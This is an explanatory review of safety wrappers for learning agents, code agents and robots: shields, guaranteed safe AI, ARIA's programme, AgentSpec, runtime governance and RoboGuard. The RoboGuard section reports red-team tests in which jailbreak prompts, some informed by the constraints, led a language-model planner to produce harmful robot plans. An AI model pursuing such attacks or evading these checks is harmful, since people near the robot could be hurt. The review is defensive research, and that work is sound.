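The Simplex architecture relies on a set of states that the backup controller never leaves, and engineers usually have to design that controller themselves. If they can list what each action might lead to, a computer can find the safe states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Before the agent starts, a program works out which actions are safe in each state of a model. The resulting wrapper, called a shield, blocks all other actions during training and afterwards.

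The program needs a safety specification and a finite model of the environment. As with Simplex, it requires no information about how the agent works. The environment model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, it might include buildings and wind but not the address on the parcel.

### A corridor that ends in a stairwell

In an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. Cell 5 is a stairwell, which the robot must never enter. Cell 4 is a ramp so steep that the robot always slides from it into the stairwell. A step left moves the robot exactly one cell, or leaves it in place if it is in cell 1. A step right moves it one cell or, if it slips, two.

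Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method, which works backwards from the states that violate the specification. Let D₀ be the set of those states. The program then repeats one step:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus every state in which each available action could lead into Dₖ

The procedure stops when a round adds no new states. Every state outside the final set D is safe, and in each safe state the shield allows only actions that can't lead into D.

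In the corridor, D₀ contains only cell 5. The first round adds cell 4, because a robot there slides into the stairwell whatever it does. The next round adds nothing, because a robot in cell 3 can still step left. The safe set is therefore cells 1 to 3.

| Cell | A step left leads to | A step right can lead to | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | Left and right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | Left only |
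| 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 | Left only |

A filter that blocked only actions with a chance of leading straight into the stairwell would allow "right" in cell 2. The robot could then slip onto the ramp, where no action can keep it from falling into the stairwell. The shield blocks "right" in cell 2 because it accounts for everything that could follow. Its safe set contains exactly the viable states of the model.

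As in the proof for Simplex, every permitted step keeps the robot in the safe set. Every safe cell also has at least one permitted step, so the robot never reaches the stairwell.

Suppose the real floor is wet and the robot can slip two extra cells. A step right from cell 1, which the shield allows, can now end on the ramp, and the robot falls down the stairs. The proof is correct, but only for a floor on which robots slip at most one extra cell.

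Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit. They treat the calculation of the shield as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent wins if the environment does anything the model rules out. The shield's guarantee therefore holds only as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows.

### Shields for learning agents

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need to take the shield into account. But an agent that trains behind this second kind of shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training, as Alshiekh and colleagues note.

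Their example of a hot water tank shows how much planning a small specification can require. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The agent can still learn which water levels save energy, which the designers didn't have to model.

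Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate shields on simulated delivery drones. In one test, a second drone shared the airspace, and they modeled it as trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned to deliver parcels in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because it didn't have to crash to learn to keep away from the other drone.

Planning for the worst case can rule out useful actions. In another test, each cell of the map had a 5 per cent chance of wind pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the drone earned more reward with these shields than with the strictest one or none. Both tests used grid worlds, where a model can match the environment exactly, so they don't show how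 well shields work when the model is wrong.

A shield that allows some risk calls an action safe if, afterwards, the agent could still keep the probability of harm within a chosen number of steps below a threshold. This limits each decision but not necessarily the whole journey. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a risky action at each of four steps, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time. The specification limits the total risk to 10 per cent. At every step the shield allows the risky action, because the agent could play safe from then on. An agent that takes it all four times has a total risk of:

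1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A shield could instead keep track of the risks already taken and forbid further ones, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

### Why proofs about software can be exact

For some software, the model is the system itself. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a project on zlib, a compression library built into almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The proof covers the program's own instructions, so nobody had to estimate how the program behaves.

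Even this guarantee assumes that the computer carries out the instructions correctly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

To model a real corridor, someone has to divide its continuous floor into a finite number of cells. Suppose each cell is 1 metre long and a step to the right carries the robot between 0.9 and 1.3 metres. From the left end of cell 1, the robot ends up in cell 1 or 2. From the right end, it ends up in cell 2 or 3. The model records only which cell the robot is in, so to be safe it must include all three outcomes. Part of the "slip" in the corridor example could therefore come from the coarse grid rather than the floor.

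This kind of approximation can preserve a guarantee if the model includes everything that could really happen, but the shield then also blocks some safe moves. A robot at the left end of cell 2 could take one step right and stop well short of the ramp, but the shield blocks the step because a robot at the right end of the cell might not.

Smaller cells restore some of that freedom but make the model much larger. Suppose a model describes a robot by its position in two dimensions, its heading and its speed, and a person by position and velocity in two dimensions. If each of these eight quantities has 100 possible values, the model has 100⁸ states, or 10 million billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can avoid a grid with techniques such as barrier functions, which are formulas that mark the edge of a safe region. They still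 need a model of how the machine moves.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to much more capable AI systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" approach, of which a shield is a small example, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier may prove that the system never violates the specification, or it may put an upper limit on the probability that it does.

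Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for proving safety in a model of the world with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper also compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but a bridge doesn't choose its own actions, and its surroundings are easier to describe than a family kitchen.

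Writing models and proofs by hand for such systems would take too much expert labour, so the proposal relies on AI to do much of it. People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check the proof, but there is no such automatic check for the world model or the specification.

The paper outlines applications to driverless cars and household robots. Next to the corridor, they show how quickly the task grows:

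| System | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot | Five cells and the possible slips | Never enter cell 5 |
| Driverless car | Defined traffic scenarios, including the car's parts, other road users and the weather | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core that applies outside the defined scenarios |
| Household robot | Different homes and tasks, and the robot's own constraints | Do the chores, adapt to the person's needs and cause no harm |

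The entry for household robots mostly restates the goal, because it leaves "harm" undefined. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word is vague, and that a measurable substitute may no longer measure real harm once a capable system optimises for it. A robot told to minimise contact force might let an elderly person fall rather than catch them.

### ARIA's gatekeeper and its change of direction

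The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to build a version of this proposal. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme aimed to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. One suggested use was balancing Britain's electricity grid, which cost £7 billion in 2022/3.

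The plan had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and real-world applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work on applications in safety-critical sectors.

ARIA dropped the machine learning strand later that year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. He also wanted to move towards software security, partly because researchers get feedback faster there.

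A revised plan followed in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the £18 million for machine learning went to the mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

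The change reduced support for physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, although first-round projects can run to completion. It is instead giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

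The physical project the page describes in most detail concerns the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. These are early results, and the page reports no gatekeeper controlling a physical machine. Ammann's plan mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a long list of possible applications.

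Ammann still expects the tools to reach physical systems as they mature, and ARIA's reasons for the change don't include any finding that proofs about such systems are impossible. The design she describes for physical systems has a main controller, a monitor and a backup, as in Simplex. The new emphasis fits the difference between software and continuous worlds, since security researchers can write a proof about the actual code.

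Such proofs can also help protect physical machines from hacking. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that put formally verified software into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. A robot with similar protection would be harder to hack, but it could still pour boiling water on a hand its camera missed.

### Can anyone verify a model of a kitchen?

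Critics of the approach argue that an open environment such as a home is too complex to model accurately enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) support this worry in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where they write that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a safety-critical system, even without AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model, because engineers can test written assumptions and look for exceptions, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be so for such a system,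 but a household robot can scald someone without understanding much about its surroundings.

A more practical reply is to limit where the machine works. A warehouse operator can fence off an area, keep the floor dry and admit only trained staff. The model then has to describe only that area, which the operator can change to fit the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a machine's operating conditions into very small domains, or micro-ODDs, so that the safety system depends less on AI perception. A family won't control its kitchen this strictly, though, and a home robot that stops working whenever a visitor arrives would be of little use.

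Designers can also make the model more pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend describing people by a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what they will do, and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the range. Designers then don't need an accurate model of human psychology. But a wide enough range can stop the machine from acting at all. If the corridor model allows two extra cells of slip, the shield also forbids "right" in cell 1, so the robot can never move right. A kitchen robot whose model allows a child to dart out from behind any cupboard at any moment might never be able to lift a hot pan.

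If certainty is out of reach, a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose that chance is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that a system with a proof of safety over n steps will then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour day. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees about a 97.2 per cent chance of a safe day. The true figure may be higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But guaranteeing less than a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per day would require an ε below about one in 29 billion.

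Trials alone can't establish such a small number, because the robot would need about 900 years of continuous operation to make 29 billion decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Strong evidence from the design can extend that period roughly tenfold, but this requires understanding almost completely how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The formula is therefore most useful for showing how good a model would need to be.

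A shield must also know which state the robot is in. If a robot in cell 2 of the corridor mistakes its position for cell 1, the shield allows a step right and the robot may slip onto the ramp, even though the model of the floor is correct. The shield can guard against this by permitting only actions that are safe in every cell where the robot might be, so it would forbid "right" whenever the robot might be in cell 2. This works if the designers know how large the error can be, which is hard to establish for a camera system that sometimes fails to recognise a person at all. Bloomfield and Rushby advise combining different kinds of sensors and methods so that perception relies less on any one AI system.

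Monitoring can reveal that an assumption has failed. Ammann's plan includes checking whether new observations fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want driverless cars to do the same and switch to a backup before leaving the conditions they were designed for. The backup would rely on less demanding assumptions about the surroundings.

The warning also has to come early enough. If the corridor had ten more cells to the left of cell 1, a robot that slipped two extra cells near the far end could detect the error, stop relying on the model and call for help. In the original corridor, the first such slip from cell 1 puts the robot on the ramp. To be warned before that, the robot would need to detect the cause of the slip directly, for example with a sensor for water on the floor ahead.

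## AgentSpec: one rule language for code agents, robots and cars

To build a shield, engineers need a model of everything an action could lead to. A simpler wrapper compares each planned action with written rules, so the same software can check an agent that copies files and one that pours water. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing such rules and applies it to a code-writing agent, a household robot and a driverless car.

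### Triggers, conditions and enforcement

An AgentSpec rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money. The condition is a set of yes-or-no tests that must all come out true for the rule to take effect. The enforcement is the response, which can end the task, ask the user for approval, carry out a prepared action, or tell the language model which rule it broke so that it plans a different step.

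Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who regularly sends money to a son called Bob. Each transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. The user therefore has to confirm a payment to a new colleague also called Bob, but not one to the son.

The researchers built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used toolkit for language-model agents. A LangChain agent works in a loop: the model plans an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. AgentSpec checks its rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes the task. Rules for a code agent and a household robot have the same form:

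| Part of the rule | Code agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `@inspect_print_untrusted_source` | `@stop_pouring_damage` |
| Trigger | `PythonREPL` (the agent is about to run Python code) | `pour` (the robot is about to pour something) |
| Condition | `request_untrusted_source` and `write_to_io` (the code contacts a website outside an approved list and outputs what it finds) | `!is_into_wettable_object` (the target is not on a list of things that may get wet; "!" means "not") |
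| Enforcement | `user_inspection` (ask the user) | `stop` (end the task) |

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The rule ends the task before the robot pours, which saves the laptop but leaves the robot beside it with a full mug. The rule could instead trigger a prepared action, such as emptying the mug into the sink, but a designer would have to think of one for each hazard.

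Neither rule checks what an action could lead to. AgentSpec tests only the conditions someone has written, so unlike a shield, it does not prove that a permitted action leaves the agent in a viable state.

### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the main tests by hand.

| Agent | Rules | Tests | Reported result | Where the conditions get their facts |
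|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 25 | 750 risky instructions | Over 90% of unsafe executions stopped | The text of the program |
| Household robot | 12 | 250 hazardous tasks in a simulator | No hazardous task completed | The planned steps and the simulated objects |
| Driverless car | 6 | Eight scenarios in which the car had broken traffic rules | Full compliance | The driving software's description of the scene |

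In the code tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. Two of the 25 risk categories account for most of the unflagged programs, because the agent's programs there didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent, which seems to be the basis for the headline figure. Flagged programs went to a human reviewer, a role the researchers played themselves. They judged 58 programs harmless and let them run, so the wrapper and the reviewer together blocked 275.

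The rules performed worst on side channels, which are flaws that leak a secret indirectly, such as through how long a program takes to run. They flagged only three of 25 programs in that category.

The household tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs in a simulated home. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten categories, one of which was already at zero. It still completed 54.26 per cent of the safe tasks, down from 58.62 per cent, so the rules weren't simply stopping everything.

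However, the hazards were repetitive, and the pouring rule alone prevented 96 risky scenarios. The researchers also based their rules on descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result is better evidence that the language can express known hazards than that designers will anticipate the hazards of a real home. This weakness is common in the field. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, finds that tests of embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

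The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and scenarios from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing the behaviour of driverless cars. In one scenario the car had entered a junction on a red light, and in another it had got stuck behind a stationary vehicle. AgentSpec enforced rules adapted from FixDrive, so the perfect score mainly shows that it can apply rules already designed for these failures. Wang and colleagues report no road trials.

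The driving rules are less blunt than the household one. When a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, the collision rule changes the car's settings for following, yielding and overtaking. This lets the car keep driving, which matters because stopping in the fast lane was one of the violations.

Checking the rules takes very little time. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and testing its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the robot. Whole tasks took 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 for the robot. These figures exclude the delays when a rule requires a person's approval or has the language model reconsider. Those delays can last seconds or longer, which is enough time for a robot's surroundings to change.

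### Rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the code agent and the robot, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code. For driving, they gave it no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

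For the household robot, the researchers report a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent. Precision normally means the share of interventions that were justified, and recall the share of hazards caught. But they also describe 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases the rules stopped. About 29 per cent of hazards got past the rules if the recall figure is right, but only about 4 per cent did if the other description is right.

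One faulty rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove but missed a kettle full of wine. The driving rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. All three were valid AgentSpec programs, so a syntax check would not have found the errors.

### What carries over from software to robots

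The rule syntax and the interception point need no changes for a robot, provided that the robot's software works through named steps. A wrapper can pause a "pour" step before it begins, just as it can pause a Python program before it runs. An operator can also keep the same kind of audit record for both, showing which rule applied to each action and what happened next.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system that gives a mobile robot checkpoints like those coding agents use. Before the robot moves, ordinary code takes a fresh measurement of the free space around it and shortens or blocks the move if necessary. The language model can't skip or override this check. The paper lists force limits and safety around people among the unsolved problems.

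Checking whether a rule's conditions are met is the part that carries over least well from software to robots. A wrapper protecting a folder can read the exact file path in a command, but a rule for when "a person is near" depends on an estimate. Suppose an arm must stop if anyone is within 1 metre, and the camera system's distance errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The system will place a person standing exactly 1 metre away beyond the limit half the time. Moving the trigger distance out to 1.4 metres means the arm fails to stop for that person only about 2 per cent of the time, but it will also stop half the time for someone 1.4 metres away. No trigger distance helps if the system doesn't detect the person at all. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that a planner can't enforce a constraint on a hazard that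 the robot failed to perceive or linked to the wrong object.

The pouring rule would let the robot pour onto a child's hand held over a mug, because a mug is allowed to get wet. A second rule could forbid pouring near a hand, but it would work only if the robot detected the hand.

Some facts about software are also hard to establish. Wang and colleagues' website rule scans a program's text, and they acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. The side-channel rule missed most of its target programs even though every line was available. A wrapper can rely on facts the computer records directly, such as a file path or payment amount, but it has to infer whether a program leaks secrets or a person is nearby. A robot's rules depend on such inferences far more often than a code agent's do.

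*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) objects that AgentSpec and similar tools inspect each call in isolation, a criticism that applies to both kinds of agent. A robot might put a metal spoon in a bowl and later put the bowl in a microwave, and each step could pass its own rule. The criticism fits the published examples better than the language itself, whose formal definition lets a condition use the whole history of the task. A designer could write a rule that checks whether a metal spoon was put in the bowl earlier, but would have to foresee the combination.

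### Supervision during the action

A check made before an action starts can't catch a danger that appears during it, such as a person walking up while the robot's arm is moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "runtime governance" layer that keeps supervising the robot until the action is over.

Each of the robot's skills comes with a manifest, a short description that the layer can read. The manifest for grasping an object requires that the object is visible and the arm is ready, lists the risk as medium, and gives "release and retract" as the way to undo the action. The layer first checks whether the skill is allowed in the current setting. It can then approve the request, refuse it, pass it to a person or modify it, for example by reducing the force when people share the room. During the movement, a watcher compares sensor readings with the rules.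 If something goes wrong, a recovery manager chooses a response, such as retrying, returning to an earlier safe state or handing over to a person.

Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 randomised trials per task. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, as did two methods that check only beforehand, including one modelled on RoboGuard, which derives its rules from a robot's map. When the researchers introduced violations after an action had been approved, those two methods detected none of them, while the watcher detected 61.3 per cent. The robot carried on unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases, down from 100 per cent.

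The researchers chose the detection rate themselves, so it is weak evidence of how well real sensors would perform. They gave the watcher a fixed chance of noticing a violation in each of four settings, from 30 to 90 per cent, with an average of 60. It detected people coming too close only 24.8 per cent of the time, mainly because it looked for them only in the setting meant for spaces shared with people. That check would not protect someone who wandered into a supposedly empty area.

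Repeated checks can make up for a weak detector. If the watcher has a chance s of noticing a violation at each check, its chance of noticing it within k checks is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s at 30 per cent, five checks give an 83 per cent chance of at least one detection. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a camera that can't see a child behind a cupboard door will miss the child every time. The arm also keeps moving while the five checks run.

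The recovery results support the design more clearly. The layer recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path, compared with 32 to 38 per cent for the two methods without a recovery manager. Returning to an earlier state worked only 53.3 per cent of the time, partly because some skills can't be reversed. These figures also come from simulation, but they reflect a real gap in wrappers that can only allow or block an action. Qin and colleagues say AgentSpec has no recovery function. This is slightly harsh, because AgentSpec's prepared actions could include a recovery step, but the language doesn't help a designer choose one.

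Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the layer's checks. The proof assumes there is only one route to the motors, and it doesn't show that the checks receive accurate information. If the layer crashes, all actions halt, which the researchers acknowledge could cause failures when time is short. The design also needs separate, named skills, so it doesn't directly fit a VLA's continuous output.

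### Action contracts

Approving a step called "move the vial" doesn't specify, for example, how hard the robot may grip or how anyone will know the move succeeded. *Physical AI*, a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggests an action contract for the planner, controller and monitoring software to share. The contract would state what the action is for, what must be true before it starts, which contacts and forces are allowed, when it must stop and what evidence would confirm the result. The paper offers this as one possible mechanism and reports no test of it.

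Their most detailed example is a similar contract for a laboratory robot that moves a capped vial from one holder to another. Before starting, the robot must confirm the vial's identity, check that the destination is empty and have a recent enough estimate of the vial's position. Its permission to move expires after a set time, even if the software supervising the task has crashed. The move counts as successful only after the robot has let go, moved back and observed that the right vial is in the new holder, the old holder is empty and the gripper holds nothing.

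The contract treats "unknown" as separate from "false", whereas an AgentSpec condition can only be true or false. Suppose the robot places the vial but the connection fails before it reports back. If the supervising software treats this as a failure and repeats the command, the robot may grasp at an empty holder or move a second vial. Under the contract, the software records the outcome as unknown and checks both holders before doing anything else.

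*GARV* (2026) applies the same caution to a robot's plans. Its contracts list every movement an action might produce, and a plan counts as safe only if all those movements satisfy the safety specification. If the contract doesn't cover a possible movement, the plan remains unresolved.

An "unknown" answer helps only when the robot recognises that it is uncertain. The Shanghai researchers accept that a learned perception system can misidentify a vial, and recommend a second sensor or repeated observation for important decisions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) states that its safety result requires sensors to return true values and nothing else to change between a reading and the action that follows. The second assumption is plausible on the Moon, where people are unlikely to be nearby, but not in a family kitchen.

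### Robotics methods for conversation

Researchers have also applied safety methods from robotics to language models. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that a conversation can go wrong gradually, much as a robot can drift towards a dangerous position through a series of acceptable moves. Their "Grounded Observer" checks a language model's proposed reply against rules before the user receives it. If the reply fails, the model has to try again or the system uses a prepared response.

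The rules can allow some tolerance. One requires an empathetic reply when a user is frustrated. Let e be the reply's empathy score, τ the required score and ε the tolerance. The observer accepts the reply if:

τ − e ≤ ε

With a required score of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.05, a reply scoring 0.47 passes and one scoring 0.21 fails. With a tolerance of 0.01, both would fail.

Ramnauth and colleagues have used the method for small talk, conversation practice with autistic adults at home, and helping upset children calm down at school. All three projects included a physical robot. In the homes, the system also used a camera and a microphone to decide whether to start a conversation, and it stayed silent if several people seemed to be talking. In the school, the observer sometimes had to let the robot interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, although interrupting normally counts as rude.

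The method has the same weakness as a robot's proximity rule because it relies on an estimate, in this case of the user's frustration. A reply can satisfy the empathy rule even when the system misjudges the user's mood. Ramnauth and colleagues make this comparison, noting that guarantees in robotics are limited by the accuracy of the sensors and estimates they depend on.

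## RoboGuard: checking a language model's plan before a robot carries it out

An AgentSpec rule protects against a hazard only if somebody foresaw it, which is a serious limit for a robot entering a building nobody has described to it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety wrapper that starts from a few general rules and uses a language model to work out what they require in each place. RoboGuard is meant for robots whose planner is also a language model, which turns a person's request into a list of commands.

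### From general rules to constraints

Before deployment, a designer gives RoboGuard a short list of rules and a description of the commands the robot can carry out. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The commands included `goto`, which sends the robot to a place, and `inspect`, which makes it examine an object.

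As the robot explores, it builds a map that lists places, objects and the connections between them. The map might record, for example, that a person is on a particular stretch of pavement. A second language model, the checker, receives this map as text, along with the rules and the list of commands. It reasons in writing about what each rule requires in that place, then writes constraints on the robot's commands. If the map contains a construction area, the rule about hazards might become:

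G(!goto(construction_area))

This means that at every step of the plan (G), the robot does not (!) go to the construction area.

The checker never receives the user's request, so a user who gets the planner to treat a harmful task as harmless has no direct way to influence the checker. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a similar separation in a system called SAFER, in which a second model adds safety checks independently of the planner's context.

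The drawback of this separation is that the checker can't take the user's purpose into account. A person who wants a hammer to hang a picture and a person who wants one to hit somebody may get the same list of commands from the planner, and the checker has to allow it for both or forbid it for both.

### The doorway rule

Some rules depend on the order of events. A robot that must not block a doorway may still need to pass through it, so a ban on going there would be too strict. RoboGuard writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The checker's instructions include a pattern for rules against blocking a place, which for a doorway gives:

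G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway)))

The arrow means "implies", and F means "now or at some later step". So whenever the plan sends the robot to the doorway, a later step must take it somewhere else.

A program converts the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the plan one command at a time. The doorway rule needs two states, "clear" and "must leave". The automaton accepts a plan if the state after the last command is "clear".

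| Plan | State after each command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the hall, the doorway, then the desk | Clear, must leave, clear | Accepted |
| Go to the hall, then the doorway | Clear, must leave | Rejected |

If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the whole plan and replaces it with the safety constraints themselves. The robot then does only what the constraints require, and if they are all prohibitions, it can satisfy them by standing still.

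The doorway formula sets no time limit, so a robot that waits in the doorway for an hour before leaving still satisfies it. The formula also refers to commands rather than positions. Read literally, a plan would satisfy it if the robot went to the doorway and then answered a question without moving, because answering is a step other than "go to the doorway". *EvoPlan* (2026) uses a related language, signal temporal logic, to constrain measurements of the robot and its surroundings as it moves.

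### Tests in simulation and on a wheeled robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour: detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a dangerous area, spying on someone and driving into someone. They phrased the request for each behaviour in ten ways and tried all 70 versions in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings, for 210 trials per type of prompt. The planner and the checker both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

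Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all openly harmful requests. Other prompts were designed to defeat its safety training, and the most effective of these led it to produce unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of trials. RoboGuard reduced the share that got past it to 2.3 per cent. That share rose to 5.2 per cent when the prompts drew on full knowledge of the map and RoboGuard's constraints.

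The researchers then tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot that maps its surroundings with a camera and a laser scanner. All 35 of the specially designed prompts led to unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. At the 95 per cent confidence level, zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent. Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard did better on the robot than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder.

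With RoboGuard, the success rate on safe tasks stayed at 100 per cent in both settings. These tasks were simple, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so the result is weak evidence of how often RoboGuard would obstruct more complicated work.

The checker stopped more unsafe plans when it reasoned in writing before it wrote the constraints. In simulated office buildings, 4.3 per cent of unsafe plans got through with written reasoning and 12.8 per cent without it. Making the checker's output more random raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7 per cent but did not change the rate with reasoning.

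A designer can also change the rules to suit the job. For a robot that helps after disasters, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, because the robot has to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. RoboGuard then cut the share of unsafe plans that got through from 97.5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and again allowed every safe task.

### What the proof covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the constraints the checker wrote, whatever plan the planner proposes. The guarantee therefore holds even if a malicious user completely controls the planner. The argument resembles the one for Simplex, with the constraints as the backup.

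The proof doesn't establish that the constraints express what the rules mean, and the automaton can't enforce a constraint that the checker fails to write. In the trials, missed constraints often involved the order of events or objects with more than one use. In some, for example, the checker had to treat a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

The proof also assumes that the map is correct. In one demonstration, the Jackal received a prompt to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. If the camera had missed the person, the map would have shown an empty room, and the automaton would have accepted a command to drive into the room.

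The simulations could not measure this second weakness, because the simulated sites were themselves maps, with places and objects added or removed at random. Let m be the chance that the map omits the person at risk, and c the chance that the checker fails to write the necessary constraint when the person is on the map. If an unprotected planner would always cause harm, the chance of harm with RoboGuard is:

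1 − (1 − m)(1 − c)

If c is 2.3 per cent and we assume, for illustration, that m is 5 per cent, the result is about 7 per cent, three times the rate in the simulations. A better checker could not bring this rate below 5 per cent.

The constraints also specify little about how the robot moves, such as its speed or distance from people. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable where the physics of the robot's motion is critical to safety.

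### Reading the room instead of a map

Much of the same team has since built a successor called CORE, which needs no map made in advance. A vision-language model examines the robot's camera images and marks areas as safe or unsafe. It might mark the area around a wet floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones as unsafe. CORE then adjusts the robot's motion to keep it out of the unsafe areas.

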